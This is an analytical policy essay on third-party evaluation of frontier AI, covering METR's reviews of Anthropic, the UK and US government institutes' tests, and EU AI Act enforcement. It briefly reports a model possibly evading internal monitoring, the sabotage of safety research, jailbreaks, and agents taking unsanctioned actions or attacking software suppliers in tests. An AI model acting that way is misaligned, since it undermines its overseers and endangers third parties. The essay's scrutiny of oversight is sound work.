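METR published its next review five days after the announcement, but the reviewers had not used the new access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report of August 2026, under terms that let the company veto the review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers made small changes after its comments, mostly to wording, without changing any of their conclusions.

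Anthropic had concluded that, as of 15 July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which here means a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They also doubted that the report's methods would reliably have detected a higher risk.

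Anthropic had used a benchmark of how well models conceal things to estimate whether they could evade its internal monitoring. The reviewers thought this was a poor substitute for testing the monitoring itself. Anthropic had also argued that severe misalignment that appears only in certain situations was unlikely to exist unnoticed. The reviewers said later incidents of this kind cast doubt on the whole argument.

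The private report's examples of past worrying behaviour, and of how the monitoring had responded, also changed the reviewers' minds. They now thought that two routes by which a model might sabotage safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than public information suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the passages it had withheld. They also wanted it to have people attack its monitoring system from end to end, and to add to its list of risks the possibility that AI will corrupt the company's own decisions about safety.

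This review is a better argument for outside evaluators than a simple pass or fail would have been. Its main conclusion matched Anthropic's, so a certificate that recorded only "risk: low" would have looked the same whoever signed it. The review was useful because it gave the reason for that conclusion. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm, the finding will expire, and how soon depends on how quickly models improve.

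### The November 2026 assessment

METR measured that speed in its next project. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, by the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time METR employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark results, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

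METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into a single scale for comparing models from different years. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate varies considerably with the method. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this last result may differ because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the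 current speed-up, perhaps 80%.

In its public August report, Anthropic had said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version was less certain. The private report's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

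Anthropic's public statement, though not false, would have sounded more reassuring to an ordinary reader than the company's own analysis. Only someone with access to both could have noticed the difference. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

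The public cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

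Anthropic's reason deserves some weight. If the evidence shows how a company doubled its rate of progress, publishing it could help competitors do the same, which would make the danger worse. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. Other scientists' opinions would have been most useful on this material.

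These redactions don't show how the new October terms will work, because METR began the assessment two months before Anthropic announced them. The redaction right METR describes covered any non-public information, while the October terms limit redactions to agreed categories. A category such as "information that could help competitors" could still cover most of the same evidence. A later report by the embedded team will show whether the categories are narrow in practice.

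### How independent is METR?

Anthropic defines an independent evaluator as one that holds no equity in the company and does not depend on it for money or operations. SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks METR fails by any serious standard. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No" and accuses Amodei of presenting METR as something like a bank regulator to avoid real oversight. The essay, which appeared a month before Anthropic published the terms, gives no proof of that motive, but its more concrete objections are harder to dismiss.

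Gyges points out that the tokens METR accepts are the main thing developers sell. METR used most of the free tokens for its November assessment to analyse data, so they were a tool for the work rather than income. Still, an evaluator that relies on a developer's model to analyse evidence about that developer is in a slightly awkward position, and it would have to pay a large bill if the free tokens stopped.

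Gyges also traces the sources of METR's donations. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of nonprofit AI work, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it funded ARC while METR's founders worked there. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges says METR has mostly cut its ties to Coefficient Giving but recently received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that the donors always meant the money to reach METR but concedes that this is impossible to prove.

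METR has since become less dependent on any one grant. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, to pay for risk assessments, investigations of AI incidents and research on whether AI is starting to improve itself, among other projects. That is around $2 million for each of the 35 or so employees Gyges counts. With that much money, METR could keep operating if it lost a developer's goodwill. But its summary of the commitments doesn't name the donors, so readers can't tell from it whether METR is independent of people who profit from Anthropic.

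The personal ties are probably a bigger problem than the money. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties to a client would have to step aside, and that the same should apply to managers who control the accountant's career. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but disclosure doesn't remove the conflict, and readers still can't tell which parts of a report were softened by an evaluator's friendships at Anthropic.

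Embedding could make this worse through capture, the drift of an overseer towards the interests or outlook of the people it oversees. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Evaluators who work beside Anthropic's staff every day will need favours from them, such as an explanation of a confusing result or an introduction to the right engineer. They may also come to share the staff's views about which risks are serious and which criticisms are unfair. American bank regulators rotate their resident examiners between banks partly for this reason. METR would struggle to do the same, because it has only a few dozen employees and six of them are already walled off from the rest. Gyges thinks even "capture" is too kind a word, because METR was never a regulator.

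So far METR's record suggests that Anthropic has not captured it, because its reviews have become more critical over time, not gentler. In 2025 it found Anthropic's evidence strong enough to support the company's main conclusion. By May 2026 it called the evidence inadequate, and in the autumn it criticised Anthropic's methods for judging misalignment and the company's public account of how fast research was speeding up.

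On the other hand, in October 2025, in May 2026 and in both of its reviews of the August report, METR accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion that risk was low. It may well have been right every time. But outsiders have not yet seen what METR does when it thinks a model is too dangerous and Anthropic wants to release it. That would be a harder test, because a company can accept criticism of its arguments more easily than a finding that its model is unsafe to release.

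Staffing limits what METR can do, however independent it is. Anthropic employs thousands of people, and Gyges doubts that an organisation of METR's size could even record what the company does. Six people can investigate only a few important claims thoroughly, as METR's smaller team did with the speed of research, though they can choose claims that the company would prefer them to leave alone. This makes false statements risky for Anthropic but falls well short of continuous supervision. A certifier responsible for every major release from every developer would need far more people.

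Gyges calls the last objection the least serious, but it may be the most important for certification. Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and can make it leave, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its government examiner, who can also refer crimes for prosecution. Throwing METR out after such a public promise would embarrass Anthropic, and METR would presumably explain what had happened, but Anthropic would face no other penalty. No law requires it to replace METR, accept its findings or delay a model because of them.

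### Publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust an evaluator not to lie about what it saw, but they could read the evidence and disagree with its judgement on hard scientific questions.

When METR publishes its methods and data, outside scientists can notice weak inferences, whether or not friendliness toward the developer caused them. If it published only a verdict, nobody could tell a careful investigation from a lenient one. Cotra adds that these scientists have different incentives from company employees, since they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less from faster progress. Publishing the details would also help developers learn from each other's safety methods. They find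 it socially and legally difficult to share details in private, so they rely mostly on public documents, which usually lack the detail needed to copy a method.

Cotra cites METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack as an example of what she wants. METR could not publish everything, and left out its prompts and code, but she thinks a careful reader can interpret the incident about as well as she can. Readers of the November assessment could not do the same, because although METR followed the rules on disclosing redactions, they had to trust its judgement for most of the evidence that mattered. Her standard is a good one, but how often METR can meet it depends on how Anthropic uses its right to redact.

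Cotra also disagrees with much of the current enthusiasm for verification. Evaluators can only verify a claim that is precise enough to be wrong, and she thinks developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify. No company has made a set of public claims that covers all the important questions. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses about what might go wrong and looking for evidence.

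Apollo Research instead starts with the developer's claims, which embedded evaluators then test. Apollo warns that even this may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings don't affect developers' decisions. OpenAI has published its own principles for outside assessments.

Apollo's method suits certification because it would force developers to make definite claims. A certifier needs such a claim to state that something meets a standard. But a developer that chooses its own claims can avoid its weakest points. METR criticized Anthropic for leaving a risk off its list, an omission that an evaluator checking only the developer's claims would not have raised.

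Evaluators' results can be hard to compare even when they publish everything. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told a conference in October that inconsistent methods make comparison difficult and that repeating a test may require access to a model's weights. According to EconoTimes, she also warned that testing a model by itself may miss the effect of the software around it, which can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. If METR worked at Anthropic and a different organisation worked at OpenAI, each with its own methods and contract, two verdicts of "low risk" might mean different things.

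### A small pool of experts

Many of the people who could evaluate AI models already know each other. Paul Christiano, for example, led alignment research on language models at OpenAI, then left to found ARC, the nonprofit where METR began. In 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), which tests models. In 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and announced his return to ARC.

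Others have similar backgrounds. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and helped write its October review, also worked at OpenAI. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy before METR. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, and METR thanked him in some of its early publications.

None of this shows that any of them judged a model dishonestly. Christiano was qualified to test models for the government largely because of his experience at OpenAI. But when developers, evaluators and funders have trained together and read the same papers, they may share the same blind spots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people without those ties. A waiting period between jobs, like the one Brundage and colleagues propose, would do little about this. Christiano had been away from OpenAI for three years when he joined the government institute, longer than many such rules require.

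A certifier could reduce the problem by hiring from other fields. Bank examiners, accident investigators and computer security specialists know how to question confident engineers and find missing records, and few of them have friends at Anthropic. They would still need evaluators like METR's to interpret a model's behaviour, but those evaluators would no longer have to make the final decision.

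## Government institutes as evaluators in Britain and the United States

A government is an obvious candidate to make that final decision, because it can pass and enforce laws. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are public institutes that test frontier models. Neither can require a developer to hand over a model or block its release, so, like METR, they test what developers agree to show them.

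Both institutes date from November 2023, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety and its prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said that AI companies cannot "mark their own homework". The British institute, AISI, grew out of a government taskforce with an initial budget of £100 million. The American institute opened inside NIST as the US AI Safety Institute. It was renamed CAISI in June 2025 and renamed again in October 2026, but most proposals to give it more power use the name CAISI.

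### Testing by agreement

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements of their kind with the American institute in 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated their agreements to fit the Trump administration's plan for AI. The institute, since renamed CAISI, can now evaluate models before and after release.

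The administration has kept the terms private, so outsiders can't tell how long before release CAISI receives a model. Outside reviewers of frontier models have had anything from no access before release to more than 20 working days. Reviewers with more time can design tests for the particular model and rerun the ones that go wrong. *US to evaluate upcoming models* reports that the administration also did not disclose what controls it might impose on a model that tests badly.

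AISI has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. It expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began one with Microsoft in May 2026. It has tested early versions of models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, and has attacked the systems that developers use to monitor their own agents. Developers also let it test models with safeguards turned off.

The two institutes differ most in what they publish. AISI often reports on American models by name, and some of its findings must be unwelcome to their developers. In September 2026 AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compiles results from two years of its evaluations.

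CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But the recent model assessments that NIST lists on its website all cover Chinese models, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, so the government's views of American models such as Claude are harder to find. CAISI may well give American developers blunt advice in private, but that can't reassure the public.

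CAISI's guidance may prove more useful for certification than its assessments. CAISI has drafted a guide to measuring uplift and is taking public comments until February 2027. A finished guide could provide part of the common test method that frontier AI lacks.

Sexton (2026) puts CAISI's budget at $15 million in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, and considers that too small for systematic safety assessments. METR announced almost five times as much in new commitments over six months, though its donors may intend the money to last several years. AISI started with far more money and had over 30 technical researchers by May 2024.

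Even a well-funded public tester can make mistakes. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how agents in one of its cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the open internet in July 2026. AISI found no resulting harm, published an account of its errors, and said it intended to have METR review the incident independently. METR has a conflict of interest as the reviewer because it receives support from AISI.

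### A pre-release test of Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, show what a public evaluation can contribute. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. The first used capture-the-flag challenges, which require the model to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. AISI sorts these challenges by difficulty and averaged the results of five attempts at the hardest ones. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time at expert level, where no model had completed a challenge before April 2025.

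Each challenge tests a single skill, whereas a real attack requires many steps in the right order. AISI therefore also used "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model started with access to the network and could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

Mythos Preview captured the whole network in three of its ten attempts, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. It failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial site's control systems. But it got stuck in the simulation's ordinary office network, so the failure is only weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

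The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, which is a small sample. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps is more informative because it also uses the attempts that fell short. AISI expects the model would have done better with more tokens, so these results are closer to a minimum than a maximum.

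AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the simulated network had no defenders and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

AISI did not give the model a pass or a fail. It set no limit beforehand on how many steps a safe model could complete, and it published no opinion on whether Anthropic should release the model. It gave organisations useful advice to install security updates and control access to their systems, but a certifier would also have had to decide whether 22 steps was too many.

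The results also became outdated quickly. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview that completed both simulations, including Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had failed to complete. If AISI had certified that the model could not complete Cooling Tower, it would have had to withdraw the certificate.

### The international network

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their institutes in an international network. The countries were Britain, the United States, Japan, France, Germany, Italy, Singapore, South Korea, Australia and Canada. Kenya also agreed to join, but China isn't a member. Many of the institutes are small, so they have good reason to share the work. Japan's has about 23 staff, and Australia has given its institute A$29.9 million over four years.

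In July 2025 the members ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. They aimed to improve their methods, not to judge whether any model was safe. Since then the network has published lists of good practice and of open questions about testing, most recently after a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. The work is slow, but it could make results from different countries comparable.

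The International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with AISI as coordinator. The new name is accurate, because the network measures models and leaves decisions about safety to others.

Britain and the United States jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release in late 2024, and in July 2026 they tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. On a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level of attack, which the strongest models reached about 20 times.

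The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for this comparison. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Kimi K3 could therefore be more useful to a criminal even though it is the weaker model, because the criminal would have to get past the safeguards on the American models.

Kimi K3 also captured the whole simulated network once in ten attempts, less than four months after AISI reported the first model to do so. Its developer, a company outside either government's authority, planned to publish the model's weights within days. The two institutes could warn people about the model but could not delay its release.

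The institutes also could not fully test Kimi K3 because of the way Moonshot hosted it. They ran only a selection of their tests and based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single benchmark. No member of the network can send inspectors into a developer's offices in another country. This limits Britain even with friendly companies, since most of the developers that AISI tests are American. Britain could restrict Claude at home if Anthropic stopped cooperating, but it couldn't compel the company to open its records in San Francisco. The European Union's AI Office, another member, can demand information from developers that sell in Europe, but it gets that power from European law, not from the network.

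### The case for a public tester

A government institute answers to ministers, who answer to voters, and courts can review what it does. This gives it a better claim than METR or any other private body to decide how much danger is acceptable on behalf of people who never agreed to the risk. It also takes no fee from the developer. But as long as testing is voluntary, it has the same reason as METR to stay on good terms with the companies.

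Governments also know things that private testers don't. An intelligence agency may know which groups are trying to make a biological weapon and what is holding them back. A tester with that information could focus on whether a model provides the help those groups need. AISI already works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

This advantage is smaller in practice than it sounds, at least in the United States. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) points out that CAISI would need security clearances and arrangements for sharing data between agencies, which do not yet exist in usable form. She thinks getting secret information to the testers may be harder than gathering it.

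A democratic mandate doesn't guarantee public trust. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US technology policy group, more Americans chose independent experts than the government to test AI for safety. The two answers are compatible, because a government can employ experts and protect them from political pressure. But the result suggests that a public institute would have to demonstrate its independence before people believed its verdicts.

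### Political direction

The American institute's change of name in 2025 came with a change of mission. When the Trump administration dropped "safety" from the name, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. CAISI's latest change of name does not show another change in its work, because the whole federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*).

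Its current mandate is a stranger fit for a certifier. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute evaluates cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also guards American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and works to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. A European regulator could reasonably wonder which of these jobs had influenced a favourable report on an American model. A Chinese developer would have even more reason to doubt an unfavourable report on its own model, just as few Americans would accept a Chinese government institute's verdict on Claude.

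Kimi K3's results may be accurate, and Britain's involvement makes them more credible. A developer could also rerun the public benchmark. Rivals are less likely to believe results from private tests, which they cannot check.

Political control also extends to staff. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, reportedly lost his job as CAISI's director after four days, and Chris Fall replaced him. In October 2026 the administration planned to move three of the institute's officials to the White House. Whatever the reasons, a director who can be removed within a week is in a weak position to defend a finding the president dislikes.

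AISI has had fewer upheavals, but it is no more independent in law. The British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025, to emphasise threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department that housed AISI and moved the institute into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. AISI can now more easily reach the people who could act on a warning, but it is also more exposed to pressure from them. It has continued to publish critical findings since the move.

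### The Fable 5 directive

On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 that effectively suspended access to the model worldwide. According to Sexton, no systematic evaluation had shown Fable 5 to be more dangerous than other models. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, and alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. Sexton cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that traces the directive to talks between officials and Amazon's chief executive.

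The government later lifted the restrictions. Sexton complains that it neither explained why nor described any changes that had made the model safe. He also suspects unequal treatment, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and faced no such order. But he bases the similarity on a comparison of the models' programming ability, and two models can program equally well while one has much weaker safeguards.

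The directive shows that a government, unlike a nonprofit, can take a model off the market in a day. There is good reason for a government to have this power, since a dangerous jailbreak can appear long after a model passes its tests, and officials may not have weeks for a full evaluation.

The government's own evaluators did not make the decision, and a rival with a good contact in Washington had more visible influence on it than they did. CAISI and the office that handles export controls are both in the Commerce Department, so the government could have asked CAISI to reproduce the jailbreak, compare Fable 5 with its rivals, and confirm that a repair worked. If it had published those findings, customers would have learned why they lost the model and why they got it back, and other developers would have learned what to avoid.

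### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over a contract. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

Two courts have since disagreed about such designations. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the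 full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

An army has sensible reasons to avoid a supplier that could alter a weapon system during a war. But that concern applies to any developer that can update its models, and it has nothing to do with whether Claude would help a terrorist. A foreign buyer who hears that the US government considers Anthropic a "risk" could easily mistake a dispute over terms of use for a failed safety test.

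*GPT 6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, compares two conflicting statements about Anthropic that US officials made in the first week of September. Lutnick, whose department runs CAISI, said "we trust Anthropic" because the company had "done what we asked". Two days later Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, said the company was still a supply-chain risk. Neither remark refers to a test result. Lutnick's is arguably more worrying for a certifier, since it makes trust depend on obedience.

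None of this proves that CAISI has altered a finding to suit the Pentagon or anyone else, and the disagreement suggests that no single official controls the government's view of a company. But CAISI's mandate requires it to work with the Defense Department on evaluations, and it has a separate agreement to help the government's purchasing agency evaluate AI products. A developer in a contract dispute might hesitate to show its weaknesses to a tester that works closely with its customer. A law could help by barring CAISI from sharing confidential results with purchasing officials and requiring it to publish the reasons for any adverse finding.

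### Compulsory testing before release

The developers have proposed replacing the voluntary agreements with compulsory tests. OpenAI published a plan in early June 2026, and Anthropic followed eight days later with one modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aircraft safety. Sexton's proposal came in August. The proposals differ on whether a bad result should stop a release.

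| Arrangement | Who would test | Could a bad result stop the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Current agreements | CAISI, with the developer's consent | No, although officials may use other powers, such as export controls |
| OpenAI's plan | CAISI | No. The developer decides, and publishes the findings and its response |
| Anthropic's plan | A regime like the one for aircraft | Yes. The government could block or reverse a deployment |
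| Sexton's proposal | CAISI, or private verifiers licensed by the government | Yes |

OpenAI's version has the advantage that no official could keep a model off the market for political reasons. Khan accepts this as a legitimate aim and thinks publicity and legal liability could deal with most risks. These measures would do little about the worst risks, such as a biological attack, because suing the developer afterward would not undo the harm.

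Her more important objection is about capacity. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release a model without penalty if CAISI ran out of time to finish evaluating it. The test would therefore bind developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and equipment to keep up with them, and a heavy workload would weaken it.

CAISI has completed roughly two assessments a month since 2024. Suppose that two a month is the most it could properly complete, and that developers submitted three models a month. Under OpenAI's rule, one model a month would go on sale without a finished evaluation, unless CAISI rushed all three. If every model had to wait for its evaluation instead, a dozen would be waiting by the end of a year.

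Waiting would be safer in the short run, but it would create another way to abuse the system. An administration that disliked a developer could hold up its models by working slowly, without ever having to defend a refusal. Sexton favours a real power to block models, but he warns that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years over a decision, while AI developers release new models every few months. He also warns that a future White House could use the power for reasons other than safety. He wants decisions to block a model to have time limits and to be reversible where possible.

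Khan suggests that if CAISI misses a deadline, the result could be a limited extension instead of automatic permission. This seems the best of the three rules, provided that CAISI has to explain publicly why it needs more time. But an extension only helps an agency that can almost keep up with its reviews, and one with a permanent backlog would need an extension for every model.

Sexton wants Congress to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, more than six times its present budget. Khan doubts that the main shortage would be computing power, since running a model costs much less than training one. CAISI would need to compete with developers' salaries and build secure facilities for classified work. She also wants conflict-of-interest rules and waiting periods for people it hires from developers.

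Even with enough money, CAISI would need to decide what to measure. OpenAI wants it to develop methods with developers, including ways to measure how much AI is speeding up its own development. Some cooperation is unavoidable because much of the expertise is inside the companies. But whoever writes the test largely determines who passes, so a law that looks neutral could end up enforcing the industry's own standards. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having outsiders validate them, and leaving the final wording to the government.

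She also questions a common assumption in American proposals, that the government should license private companies to do much of the checking. Governments usually license private checkers when there are too many products for officials to examine themselves. The United States has only about five frontier developers, so she argues that government testers might be quicker to set up and harder for the industry to capture. The argument is weaker if officials have to examine every new version and everything developers use internally, but it applies well to the few major releases that a government would most want to stop.

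## The European Commission as inspector

Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the European Commission has legal powers that AISI and CAISI lack. It can demand a developer's records, examine its model, fine the developer, and take the model off the European market. The Commission, the EU's executive, does most of this work through its AI Office. The Commission does not issue safety certificates for frontier models, and developers can release models in Europe without its approval. It intervenes if it suspects a breach or a serious risk.

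The strictest rules are for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can add other models with similar capabilities or impact to this group. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

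These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. A law called the Digital Omnibus on AI amended parts of the Act, but the Commission's July 2026 text shows no change to the enforcement powers described below.

### From a question to a fine

Suppose a developer says that its new model gives no significant help with biological weapons, and the AI Office doubts it. The office would probably start by discussing the claim with the developer. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical discussions "a first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where they aren't enough.

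The next step is a formal request for information under Article 91. The Commission could ask for the protocol and raw results of the developer's uplift trials. It has to state the legal basis and purpose of the request and set a deadline. It can fine a developer for sending incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

If the documents don't settle whether the developer has complied, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself. It must first consult the AI Board, where the EU's member states are represented. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, without having to show that the documents were insufficient. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing.

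*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, sets out how these evaluations work. The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have, including the source code, the weights and the computers that host the model. On paper, this goes further than METR's access to Anthropic, which normally excludes the architecture of the models. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. That would help keep test questions secret, although officials would still need a way to confirm that the logging was off.

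After a bad result, the Commission can use Article 93 to restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. It can also require the developer to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". If the developer offers its own remedy during talks, the Commission can make it binding.

The July regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. The US government did not have to give as strong a public justification when it suspended Fable 5. Requiring an apparent breach leaves a gap, because a model could be dangerous even if its developer had followed every rule.

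Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million, so a developer with €20 billion in sales could owe up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to answer. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A developer racing its rivals might accept a 3% fine in order to release a model earlier, so the power to withdraw a model is probably the stronger deterrent.

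The Commission also decides what counts as confidential in its own proceedings, subject to court review. If a developer claims that a document contains business secrets, the Commission can demand reasons, overrule the claim and disclose the document. At Anthropic, by contrast, the company makes the final decision about redactions to METR's reports.

But none of these four articles lets officials turn up at a developer's offices. A request for access states its purpose and a deadline, so the developer has time to prepare. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, but officials might not know to ask for a model that a developer kept secret.

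### The scientific panel

People outside the Commission can also prompt an investigation. A company that builds products on another developer's model can complain that the developer has broken the rules, and the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains how. The Act gives a more formal role to a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed on 1 June 2026.

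*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* sets the rules for choosing the panel's members. The Commission selects them through an open call and appoints them for renewable two-year terms. It tries to include between one and three people from each EU country and from Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from these countries. Of the 60 members on the Commission's list, 11 come from elsewhere, including two Americans. The geographic rules make the panel easier for European governments to accept, but they limit how many experts the Commission can take from the countries where most frontier developers and evaluators work.

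During their terms, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The rules do not require someone who has just left a developer to wait before becoming a member.

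The small pool of experts is visible here too. Miles Brundage, the lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, used to work at OpenAI. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research. The ban on contracts applies to members personally and doesn't clearly cover a contract between a developer and a member's employer. Three other members, Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, helped lead the drafting of the EU's safety code for developers, so the Commission may ask them for advice on rules they helped write. These ties are a reason to read the members' published declarations, though they don't disqualify anyone.

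The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert". It can do this if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model not yet counted as a systemic risk should be. An alert needs a simple majority, 31 of the 60 members. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model, require measures, or close the alert. If the Office asks the panel for more evidence, the two weeks start when the evidence arrives.

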